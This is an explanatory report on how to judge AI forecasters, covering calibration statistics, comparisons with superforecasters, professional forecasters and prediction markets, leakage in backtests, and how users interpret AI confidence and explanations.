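If an AI makes ten forecasts at 90% confidence and nine come true, that record is only about as strong as evidence for its calibration as a single miss is against it. If the AI really is calibrated, the odds in its favour grow by about 12% per forecast on average, so it takes about 26 forecasts to reach 20 to 1. At one such forecast a week, that would take six months.

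Individual records vary widely around that average. A calibrated AI has only about a 51% chance of reaching 20 to 1 after exactly 26 forecasts, because those odds require no more than two misses. It also has an 11% chance of missing five or more times, which would make it look more likely to be overconfident than calibrated. Smaller faults take much longer to detect. If the overconfident AI's "90%" events happened 85% of the time instead of 70%, it would take about 275 forecasts on average to reach the same odds.

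A single miss can be strong evidence of overconfidence when the forecast was extreme. The overconfident forecaster in the ten evenings example said "99%" about events that happened 80% of the time, so a miss at 99% is 20 times as likely from that forecaster as from a calibrated one. Such a miss should make a user look closely at how the AI reached its forecast, although a miss at 55% should hardly change anyone's opinion. This difference is another reason not to read every probability above 50% as a "yes".

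### Comparing two forecasters

Users want to know which of two AIs is better more often than they want to know whether one of them is calibrated. The most efficient way to compare them is to give both the same questions and subtract one's score from the other's on each question, which cancels out much of the effect of question difficulty.

What remains is an average gap and some random variation around it. The standard error measures how much the average gap would typically vary from one set of questions to another:

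standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of questions)

By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Two equally good forecasters would show a gap that large, in either direction, about 5% of the time.

If the differences in Brier score have a standard deviation of 0.15 per question, the standard error after 100 questions is 0.015, so an average gap of 0.017 is barely larger than its standard error. After 300 questions the standard error falls to about 0.0087, and the same gap just reaches 1.96 standard errors. A tester would need four times as many questions, or about 1,200, to detect a gap half as large.

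Even 300 questions would often be too few. If the true gap is 0.017, the measured gap will be below 0.017 about half the time and so miss the threshold. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap needs about 610 questions.

### Why related questions count for less

These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If a weather forecaster predicts whether it will rain on ten outdoor concerts in the same town on the same evening, all ten results depend on the same weather. Similarly, an AI that overrates a political party may lose points on every seat the party contests, and a tester may take that one mistake for many.

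A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that a set of related ones is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of questions, m is the number in each related group, and r is the correlation between the score differences within a group. If a test has 300 questions in 30 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of questions is 300 ÷ 3.7, or about 81. The gap of 0.017 that was just significant with 300 independent questions is then only about one standard error.

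If the differences within each group were perfectly correlated, the 300 questions would provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones. Asking an AI the same question every day for a month has much the same problem, because it produces thirty forecasts but only one outcome to judge them by.

### The professionals and the bots

These problems affect real comparisons, such as those in Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments. Each season, a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters, which Metaculus calls bots, answer the same questions. Metaculus combines each team's forecasts and computes a head-to-head score, which is a peer score with only two competitors. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead means that the leading team gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the other team did, such as 61% instead of 50%.

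The table gives the professionals' average lead per question. The 95% interval is the range of true leads reasonably compatible with the results. The interval in the last row is calculated from the p-value Wilson reports for summer 2026.

| Season | Professionals' lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| October to December 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| January to March 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
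| April to June 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 6.5 |

The bots clearly caught up between mid-2025 and spring 2026, as the lead over them fell by almost 19 points, about four standard errors. The further fall from 1.25 to 0.26 could easily be chance (p = 0.784).

The summer lead of 0.26 points has a p-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equally good. Either team could really be better by several points.

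A finding of "no significant difference" can be misleading. In the season at the end of 2024, the professionals led the bots by 8.9 points, but the interval around that lead just included zero. The test was too imprecise to show whether the bots had drawn level, and the professionals led by 17.7 and 20 points in the next two seasons.

To show that two forecasters are practically equal, a tester must decide in advance how large a gap would matter and show that the whole interval is within that limit. If only a gap of 5 points or more mattered, the spring result would be good evidence of practical equality, because its interval runs from −2.4 to 4.9. The summer result would not, although its measured lead is smaller and its p-value larger. If a gap of 2 points mattered, neither result would be enough. Metaculus warned against reading the spring result as a tie.

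The spring comparison also shows why the size of each win matters. The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the 99 questions, a share that evenly matched teams would rarely reach. But the bots won many of their questions by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly equal. Counting only wins would have made the professionals look clearly better.

The results for parts of a small test are even less reliable than the overall result. In spring, the bots were 3.5 points ahead on the 21 questions that asked for a number and 5 points behind on the 9 multiple-choice questions. These are too few questions to justify using AI for the first kind and people for the second, and Metaculus advises readers not to give the results much credence.

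### Luck among many forecasters

If 1,024 people each try to call ten flips of a fair coin, on average one of them will get all ten right. Each person's chance of doing this is 1 in 1,024, so the winner looks remarkable to anyone who doesn't know about the other 1,023. On the next ten flips, the winner can expect to get about five right, like everyone else.

A perfect record is some evidence of skill. Someone who could call 60% of coin flips correctly would be about six times as likely to get ten in a row as someone who was guessing. But if only one caller in a hundred had that skill and the rest were guessing, a person who got ten in a row would still be about 16 times as likely to be a lucky guesser as a skilled caller.

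The same thing happens on leaderboards. Wilson's summer comparison drew on 274 bots. If all of them were only as good as some baseline, and a tester checked each one for a significant lead with a 5% risk of a false positive, about 14 would seem to beat it. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, which lowers the p-value threshold here to about 0.0002. This makes false winners rare but real skill harder to detect.

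Scores on these leaderboards reflect more than luck. The spring 2026 leaderboard had 173 bots, and the leading ones had standard errors of roughly 2.3 points. If all the bots had been equally skilled, with errors of that size, the luckiest would have finished about 6 points above average. The winner, GreeneiBot2, had an average peer score of 18.9, so it was almost certainly better than the typical bot. It is much less certain that it was better than its closest rivals. Its 95% interval, 15.2 to 22.6, overlapped even that of the tenth-place bot, 9.2 to 18.6.

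Forecasters who answer few questions are especially likely to have extreme averages. One spring entry, futuresearch, had an average that would have put it in the top five, but it answered only 51 of the 297 questions. Metaculus reduces this problem by ranking bots by their total score, which put futuresearch in 41st place. But under this system, a good forecaster who joins late or skips questions will rank too low.

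A better protection is to choose the winners on one set of questions and test them on another. Metaculus did this when it picked the bot team. It selected the ten bots with the best results on questions that the professionals didn't answer, then compared the bot team with the professionals on questions both had answered. Any luck that helped a bot get selected would not carry over to the second set. Picking the best ten bots on the shared questions would have made the team look better than it was.

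Companies that sell forecasts can benefit from selection without lying. A firm might run 1,024 versions of its AI and advertise the one with the perfect record, or a hundred firms might each run one version, with only the most successful advertising. A buyer needs to know how many versions, firms and time periods the advertised record was chosen from.

Astral Codex Ten reports that one founder said an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If every bet had been fair, so that the AI gained nothing on average, its chance of doing this would have been at most 1 in 57,000, however it divided its stakes. If a million traders each started with $35 and made fair bets, up to 17 of them could be expected to do the same by luck. But far fewer than a million startups are building AI forecasters, so luck is unlikely to explain the result if the founder made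 only one attempt and counted every deposit.

Scott Alexander, who met the founder, believes the claim, but a profit that large wouldn't show that the AI's probabilities were accurate, since a trader can also make money by reacting to news faster than others. Another founder said their AI was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander accepted that this could be luck, but noted that the same company reported similar success on two prediction markets. Success in several markets is better evidence than one winning streak, as long as the company didn't try ten markets and report only the three where it won.

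## What comparisons of AI and human forecasters establish

The most widely cited comparison of AI and human forecasters is the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied that the comparison was unfair. The AI systems did forecast well, but the institute compared them with human forecasts from 2024, and most entries on its leaderboard did worse than a market price.

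### How ForecastBench works

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from templates and public data on subjects such as armed conflicts, share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from four forecasting platforms: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Many market questions concern one-off events, such as whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia.

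AI companies and researchers submit their systems' forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, so the systems can't look up the answers. Systems on the main leaderboard may use search, extra training or several models at once. Each system appears there 50 days after its forecasts are submitted.

The human forecasts come from 39 superforecasters and a larger group from the general public, who took part in a single round on 21 July 2024. On average, about eight superforecasters answered each question, and the institute uses their median answer. The overall score gives equal weight to market questions and dataset questions. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, but these counted as much as 521 dataset questions.

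### The July 2026 result

The best AI system in July came from Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind. Superforecasters were still slightly ahead overall, so the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether their lead could be due to chance. If Cassi's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, it would fall at least this far behind them 41% of the time. The figures were 16% and 15% for xAI's two submissions and 14% for Google DeepMind's.

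The institute wrote that its results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, but these p-values don't prove that the systems are equally good. The institute also warned that its adjustment for question difficulty becomes less reliable over time.

By the autumn, the best specialised AI systems scored almost as well as superforecasters. Harford gives Brier Index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for the public and just over 61 for ordinary language models. The superforecasters' squared error was about 0.0006 lower than that of the best AI systems and about 0.042 lower than the public's.

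On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, the first time any AI had done so. The institute considers this significant because market questions more often require judgment about new situations, while dataset questions suit AI, which can quickly look up data and past frequencies. But the lead was small and could easily be chance. By a later calculation, Cassi's squared error was 0.022 lower than the market's on the questions it answered, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 lower on theirs, a difference of 0.005. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' figure runs from 0.002 to 0.035.

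Entering many AI systems also raises the chance that one scores well by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who warned that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". This is a good reason to doubt the exact ranking of the top system, but a weaker reason to doubt the general finding, because systems from several companies reached about the same level. In an early ranking based only on dataset questions, 17 submissions placed above the superforecasters.

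Entrants can also gain by betting on one uncertain outcome as if it were sure. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues imagine a system asked, before the 2024 American presidential election, to forecast the events of 2025. An honest system would allow for either candidate winning. A system that assumed one candidate would win would have about an even chance of beating the honest system on every question the election affected. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether current AI systems gain from such bets, but they recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods so that one lucky guess can't decide the ranking.

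### Whether the human baseline is out of date

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human scores stay fixed at July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment's forecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. The company cites randomised research in which teams did better than individuals.

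The median forecast of about eight people captures some of the benefit of a team, but not what they might learn from each other. People may also forecast better now than in 2024, because they can use AI themselves. The July result therefore shows that the best AI systems are about level with a group of superforecasters who worked separately two years ago, but not that these systems would match a team of superforecasters today.

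Good Judgment also suspects that some market questions need little judgment. It cites two of the institute's examples: whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Past scores and temperature records are a good guide to both. The company says its clients ask about emerging risks and new geopolitical situations, where there is less data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, but anyone can check it by reading the questions.

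In a survey that the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the human baseline on ForecastBench by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Several superforecasters added that this wouldn't mean much, partly because the baseline was old and many questions depended on data.

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 and, according to Harford's October column, is still gathering the human forecasts. Those forecasts will show whether the adjustment for different questions has been misleading. Good Judgment argues that another one-off round would soon be out of date too, and proposes a continuing competition in which people and AI systems update their forecasts on questions from real decision-makers.

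Metaculus already avoids this problem, because its FutureEval tournaments use new forecasts from both people and AI systems. In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead in these tournaments, but that lead had almost disappeared by summer 2026. The best professionals may still be ahead, since Wilson reports that four of the ten outscored every individual AI system that summer.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that a system from Preseen, a company de Neufville works with, came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first.

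De Neufville compares these tournaments to exhibition matches, and a high place in them can be less impressive than it sounds. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's own studies, reports that one of its simple AI systems came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and it had mostly beaten people who answered only a few.

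### Market prices as a baseline

A market price is a hard baseline to beat because it combines the knowledge of many traders. With each market question, the institute gives forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and the superforecasters saw these prices too. An AI could therefore get a respectable score by repeating the price it was given.

In August 2026 Dominus, a pseudonymous forum author, used the institute's public data to check how many forecasters had beaten the market. For each of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus compared the entry's squared error with the market's. To allow for luck in so many tests, Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among significant results to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

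The calculation that shows the 442 entries losing to a price uses the price on the day the forecasts were due. Dominus describes it as the price they were given, which was ten days older and less accurate, with a squared error of 0.084 against 0.077. Someone who repeated the older price would therefore also score worse than this baseline on average. The institute told Dominus that it measures difficulty by the newer price because systems on the main leaderboard have search and other tools.

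The AI systems look somewhat better when compared with the older price. Dominus found that 204 of 273 leaderboard entries, or 75%, scored no higher than repeating that price would have. This count doesn't show whether the differences could be due to chance, but it suggests that most entries added nothing to the price.

In its July post, the institute agrees with Dominus about where the questions come from and the p-values for AI parity. Alur and colleagues had also noticed the problem in the institute's first results. The best language model overall had a Brier score of 0.109 on market questions, but the market price in its prompt alone scored 0.096 (lower is better).

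Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing that they could beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before correction for multiple tests. Dominus argues that these two can fairly be looked at separately because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human reference group from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out for its high rank on much of the same data.

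The institute also ran its own reference models with and without the market price. Their median Brier Index on market questions was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%. It rose to 68.1 when the models were given the price, but repeating the price would have scored 70.9.

Systems with better search depend less on the market price. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 76 market questions from ForecastBench and blocked it from the main prediction markets, except when they gave it the price themselves.

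| Forecaster | Given the market price | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without search | No | 0.116 |
| Language model without search | Yes | 0.103 |
| Market price alone | – | 0.096 |
| Language model with search | No | 0.085 |
| Language model with search | Yes | 0.075 |

With search, the system did better than the market even without access to the market price, so it wasn't just copying that price. However, this result comes from a backtest on a small number of questions.

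Good Judgment suspects that other systems do copy market prices, noting that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices the model was shown. Dominus found nine sets of forecasts with a correlation above 0.99, but cautions that a close match doesn't prove copying. About half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, where most sensible forecasters would agree. Superforecasters used the prices too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

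A *Financial Times* backtest, summarised by Good Judgment, found that an AI system predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. The AI cited market-based trackers as a main source. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for example, they were 100% sure of a cut when the market's estimate was in the low 90s. If that estimate was 92%, their squared error on the decision was only 0.006 lower than the market's. It would take many such decisions to show that they were better than the market rather than just more confident.

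An AI that is less accurate than the market can still improve on the market's forecast when the two are combined. Alur and colleagues also asked their system about 322 actively traded markets on politics, economics and technology, each at five dates. The system scored 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111, but a weighted average of the two scored 0.106, better than either. The best weights were about a third for the AI and two-thirds for the market. If the market said 60% and the AI 75%, for example, the combined forecast would be 65%. The 95% interval for the AI's weight runs from 12% to 47%, and the best weight would probably be different for another AI or market.

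### How a backtest can leak the answer

The AI had to forecast those 322 markets as if their outcomes were still unknown. A backtest is meaningful only if the system can't find out what happened, but there are several ways it could.

A model tested on past events may have seen the answers in training. Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when the model's training data supposedly ends, but these dates aren't exact. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and reported no record of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date of the meeting, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because people already expected the meeting. Testers can avoid the problem by using only events that happened after the model's release, but that leaves few questions for a new model.

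The system may also find the answer through search. Testers usually limit the search to pages dated before a cutoff, but publishers often update old pages without changing the date. Alur and colleagues asked one search service about a company's shares, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024. It returned the share price from July 2025, because an old page contained a live price display.

Search results can hint at later events even when the pages themselves haven't changed, because today's search engines rank the old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which few people outside the city would have looked for before the pandemic.

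Finally, the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher included the question in a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so no one could have confirmed a "yes" by 2025. A system that knows the date of the test and that every question has a known answer can work out that the answer is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test, and at least 10% in another, could be answered from the timing of the test in this way.

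Researchers who write questions from old news reports face a similar problem. One such test included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have thought to ask this in advance, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Simple classifiers answered more than 80% of that test's questions correctly by picking up on such clues.

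These leaks can make a system look better than it is. In 2024 Long Phan and colleagues claimed that a language model system was superhuman at forecasting, after its Brier score of 0.0934 narrowly beat a human crowd's 0.0952 on 177 past questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that the result didn't hold up on a different set of questions. The researchers had also recalibrated the system's probabilities but not the crowd's, and the crowd was ahead before that adjustment.

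Alur and colleagues took more care, using a language model to check their system's search results for leaks. They estimated that about 1.65% of the results contained one. Removing every flagged result made the Brier score only 0.2% worse. However, in a sample the researchers reviewed by hand, the checker had caught 16 leaks and missed 9, so some leaks probably remained.

Their tests also show how badly a backtest can mislead. One model, OpenAI's OSS-120b, scored 0.108 on the actively traded markets, better than the market itself. But the researchers found that 17% of its searches had leaked information, affecting 57% of the questions. Without this check, they might have concluded that the model was the best forecaster in the study, when its results were the weakest evidence.

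The surest way to rule out leaked answers is to forecast events that haven't happened yet. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system on open markets without showing it the prices. On the 64 markets that closed by the end of the month, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111 (lower is better), a difference that could be due to chance. Without search, the system scored 0.361, much worse than always answering 50%. All 64 questions resolved within about two weeks, so the results may not apply to longer-range forecasts.

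### Whether a good record carries over

Most of this evidence concerns yes-or-no questions that resolve soon and have clear answers. People often want answers to conditional questions too, such as what will happen if they choose one policy over another. According to Alexander, the institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year ago, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what conditional questions meant. Experts told Alexander in November 2026 that AI had probably improved since but was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. The institute is working on a new test.

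The evidence on long-range forecasts is also thin. The superforecasters answered 90 market questions in July 2024, and two years later only 57 had resolved. The rest presumably include many of the longest-range questions, so there is little evidence of how well even humans forecast them. AI systems might do well on such questions by finding good historical comparisons, or badly because the world changes in ways past data can't show.

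For rare events, even a long record may not show much about a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 independent events a 0.1% chance, and none happens. That result had a 90% chance if the AI was right, and a 37% chance if the real risk was 1%, ten times higher. It favours the AI's estimate over the higher one by only about 2.5 to 1, yet if the higher one is correct, an insurer who relied on the AI might be charging a tenth of the right price.

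Forecasts of AI progress show that forecasting skill in one field may not carry over to another. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of developments and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better. Alexander reports that AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, but it did.

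These misses are related, since anyone who underestimates the overall pace of AI will be wrong about many separate milestones. Some experts also told Alexander that there is no special problem with forecasting AI. But scoring well on forecasts of elections and share prices didn't guarantee good forecasts of AI progress.

Some questions have neither a market price nor an agreed way to settle them, such as whether a new manager will improve a company's culture. Forecasting platforms avoid such questions because they can't score them, so benchmarks built from those platforms omit them too. Alur and colleagues warn that access to market prices can hide weaknesses in a system that would matter in fields without markets. For these fields, tests in which the AI can't see a price are better evidence than most ForecastBench results on market questions.

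### AI forecasters in December 2026

The comparisons with skilled people and markets have different weaknesses, but they point in a similar direction.

| Comparison | Same questions for both | AI forecast before the outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | No | Yes | Best AI systems not distinguishable from superforecasters |
| Alur and colleagues, 2024 ForecastBench questions | Yes | No | AI 0.108, superforecasters 0.111; could be chance |
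| FutureEval, summer 2026 | Yes | Yes | Professionals slightly ahead; could be chance |
| Alur and colleagues, actively traded markets | Yes | No | AI 0.126, market 0.111; could narrowly be chance |
| Alur and colleagues, 64 live markets | Yes | Yes | AI 0.100, market 0.111; could be chance |

Leaked answers can't explain the FutureEval or ForecastBench results, and an old human baseline can't explain the FutureEval result. It is therefore reasonable to treat the best AI forecasters as roughly level with strong human forecasters on short-term questions that have clear answers and plenty of public information. Nobody has shown that they reliably beat superforecasters or an actively traded market. This judgment applies only to the best systems, since most ForecastBench entries did worse than the market and an ordinary chatbot may do worse than the top specialised systems.

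## What an AI's confidence, explanations and agreement with other AIs reveal

A track record shows how often an AI has been right, but someone deciding whether to act on a single forecast wants to know how reliable that forecast is. Before the outcome is known, they can look at the AI's stated confidence, its explanation, whether other AIs agree, and whether its answers to related questions are consistent. These clues are some evidence of accuracy, but usually weaker evidence than people assume.

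### Stated confidence

Researchers get probabilities from language models in two main ways. One is to read numbers that the model computes internally. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word, so if it has to answer A, B, C or D, researchers can see how much probability it gave each letter. The other way is to ask for a percentage, as chatbot users do, and the model writes the number as part of its answer. In an example from Alur and colleagues, a model put the chance that a swimmer would keep a world record at 98%, then lowered it to 97% in case the Wikipedia page that settled the question changed. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier studies found asking to be less accurate than reading the internal numbers.

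*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured calibration on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and found every model overconfident. The average gap between stated probability and actual frequency was 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and almost 40 for a version of GPT-5.2 that reasons at length, although the two were about equally accurate. More reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee better calibration.

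Models aren't always overconfident. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four AI agents each picked the correct result more often than their stated probabilities implied, with average gaps of 7 to 12 percentage points. Some of this apparent underconfidence may have been luck, because favourites also did better at this tournament than the betting odds implied. With only 104 matches, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an average gap of about 8 points by chance if a tester sorted the matches by stated probability into five equal groups. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), another football test, found no consistent bias towards overconfidence or underconfidence.

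The gaps Wang, Wang and Deng found for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that newer models still have this problem. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it gets worse as questions get harder. In an extreme case, described in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model chose 87 unsolved problems in geometric analysis and stated its chance of solving each one. Its probabilities averaged 62%, which implied about 54 solutions, but it solved 9.

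Those probabilities were still useful for ranking the problems. In random pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher stated chance 71% of the time. This figure, called the AUC, measures discrimination, with 50% being no better than guessing and 100% being perfect. The 71% is only a rough estimate because there were so few solutions, some of them to closely linked problems. For factual questions, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the AUC of models' confidence mostly between 70% and 85%. That is well above chance but not good enough to filter out errors without losing many right answers. In its example, a model that gets 25% of answers wrong would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to bring the error rate down to 5%.

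Confidence also helps to rank football forecasts. *LLM-SoccerArena* asked models for their overall confidence in each forecast, and compared each model's more and less confident forecasts. The result a model rated most likely was correct 50% of the time in the least confident group and 73% in the most confident. Some of this difference probably arises because some matches have a clear favourite, which a user could also learn from the betting odds.

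### Correcting the probabilities

If a model's probabilities are wrong in a regular way, a formula can correct them. The usual method, Platt scaling, works on the odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

corrected odds = c × (stated odds)^a

An analyst chooses a and c to fit past forecasts whose outcomes are known. If a is below 1, the formula pulls forecasts toward 50%, and if a is above 1, it pushes them toward 0% and 100%. With a at 0.3 and c at 1, for example, 99% becomes 80% and 1% becomes 20%, which is the correction the overconfident forecaster in the ten evenings needed. Changing c raises or lowers every forecast, which helps when a model overestimates the chance of a "yes". The three older models tested in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) did so by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, on questions from Metaculus.

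*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) fitted this correction on half of a set of forecasts and applied it to the other half. The correction lowered the Brier scores of four ordinary models by 0.08 to 0.10, a large improvement, but hardly changed their discrimination. It barely helped three models that the researchers had already trained for the task.

A correction may stop working when the questions change. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, fitted one to a rule-based system's forecasts from July 2024 and applied it to questions from October 2025. The Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.185 to 0.188, and separate corrections for each source of questions raised it to 0.200. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that Platt scaling, one such correction, made a forecaster built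 on GPT-5.1 about 1.7% worse. A buyer should therefore ask which questions and model version a company used to fit its correction.

Developers can also train the model itself on outcomes. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training a small model on about 2,100 resolved questions cut its average calibration gap from 18.5 points to 12.8, lower than that of any leading model in the comparison.

### What users think the AI knows

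Users may not benefit from a model's internal confidence, even if it is informative, because they usually see only the model's words. Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Their two experiments had 301 participants in total and tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia.

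Participants generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. The researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and participants may have been used to better answers. But that can't explain why participants' estimates were so much worse than the models' internal confidence at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (an AUC of 59% to 60%, compared with 75% to 78%).

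In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". People trusted the answer less when the wording was less certain and more when the explanation was longer, although the extra text didn't help them judge the answer. Their AUC was 54% with long explanations and 57% with a single sentence stating the answer and how sure the model was, a difference that could be due to chance.

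Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at responses where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these responses, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they distinguished right from wrong answers better. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help people who have no better source of answers. Most participants didn't know the subject, and when they overrode the model they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

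Confident wording is also a better sign of accuracy in some models than in others. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 49% for the smallest Llama model it tested. A user who has learned how far to trust one chatbot when it says "definitely" may therefore be badly misled by another. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were also wrong more often in Mandarin (18%) than in English (11%).

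### Explanations and evidence

An explanation can do more than raise confidence if people can check it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. The experiment is also a chapter of Sun's thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). For each claim, participants saw a medium-sized language model's verdict and a certainty score, and could open two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

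One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read what made the AI more or less certain, and a third got no explanation. The table shows how often each group used the AI's verdict.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| AI was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| High certainty | 66% | 58% | 64% |
| Low certainty | 50% | 46% | 44% |

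Participants relied on correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, whichever explanation they read. Warren and colleagues had expected the explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance, but the differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

The certainty score did affect people, who used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the others. Yet the researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right on half of them at each level of certainty. The score therefore contained no information about which verdicts were right, and people followed it anyway. (There were only four claims at each level, so the claims themselves may account for some of the difference.)

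After the task, participants rated how much they trusted the system and would be willing to rely on it. These ratings correlated at 0.43 with how often they had used its verdicts, so stated trust explained only about 18% of the variation in that use. The paper and the thesis also report negative correlations within each of the three groups, which are hard to reconcile with a positive correlation overall. The negative figures are probably mislabelled, because they fit the results for the use of evidence.

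People who trusted the AI more used its explanations more and the evidence less. They rated their trust in a questionnaire afterwards, so it isn't clear whether distrust made people check the evidence or checking made them distrust the AI.

Participants given the explanations of uncertainty said they used them in 59% of decisions, about as often as they used the documents. Some treated the listed reasons as a guide to when they should trust the system less, while others found them contradictory and confusing. For example, the AI correctly rejected the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. One reason listed for its low certainty was that an article contained the words "will 'never generate' the energy invested", which matched the claim. But the article was debunking those words, as anyone who opened it could see, so the match was no reason to doubt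 the verdict.

Explanations seem most useful for finding errors when they don't match the evidence in this way. Several participants said they had spotted faulty reasoning by noticing such mismatches. To do this they had to open the documents, and 64% of participants opened both for every claim. In earlier studies, where people had to follow links to other websites, only 10% to 28% did so. Explanations may also discourage checking, since 83% of the group without them opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% of the other two groups. All three groups had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without it.

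People can also be drawn to an explanation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people chose among AI advisors on everyday moral dilemmas. The most common choice, at 40%, was an advisor that appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. These dilemmas had no right answers, but someone choosing an investment advisor could be swayed in the same way.

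Checking an explanation of a forecast is harder than checking a fact, because no document contains the outcome yet. A user can still check whether the AI misread a source. Wang, Wang and Deng describe models that applied one coin's production timeline to another, an error that anyone who opened the source might have caught. But an explanation that passes this check may still support a poor probability estimate.

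### Agreement among AI advisors

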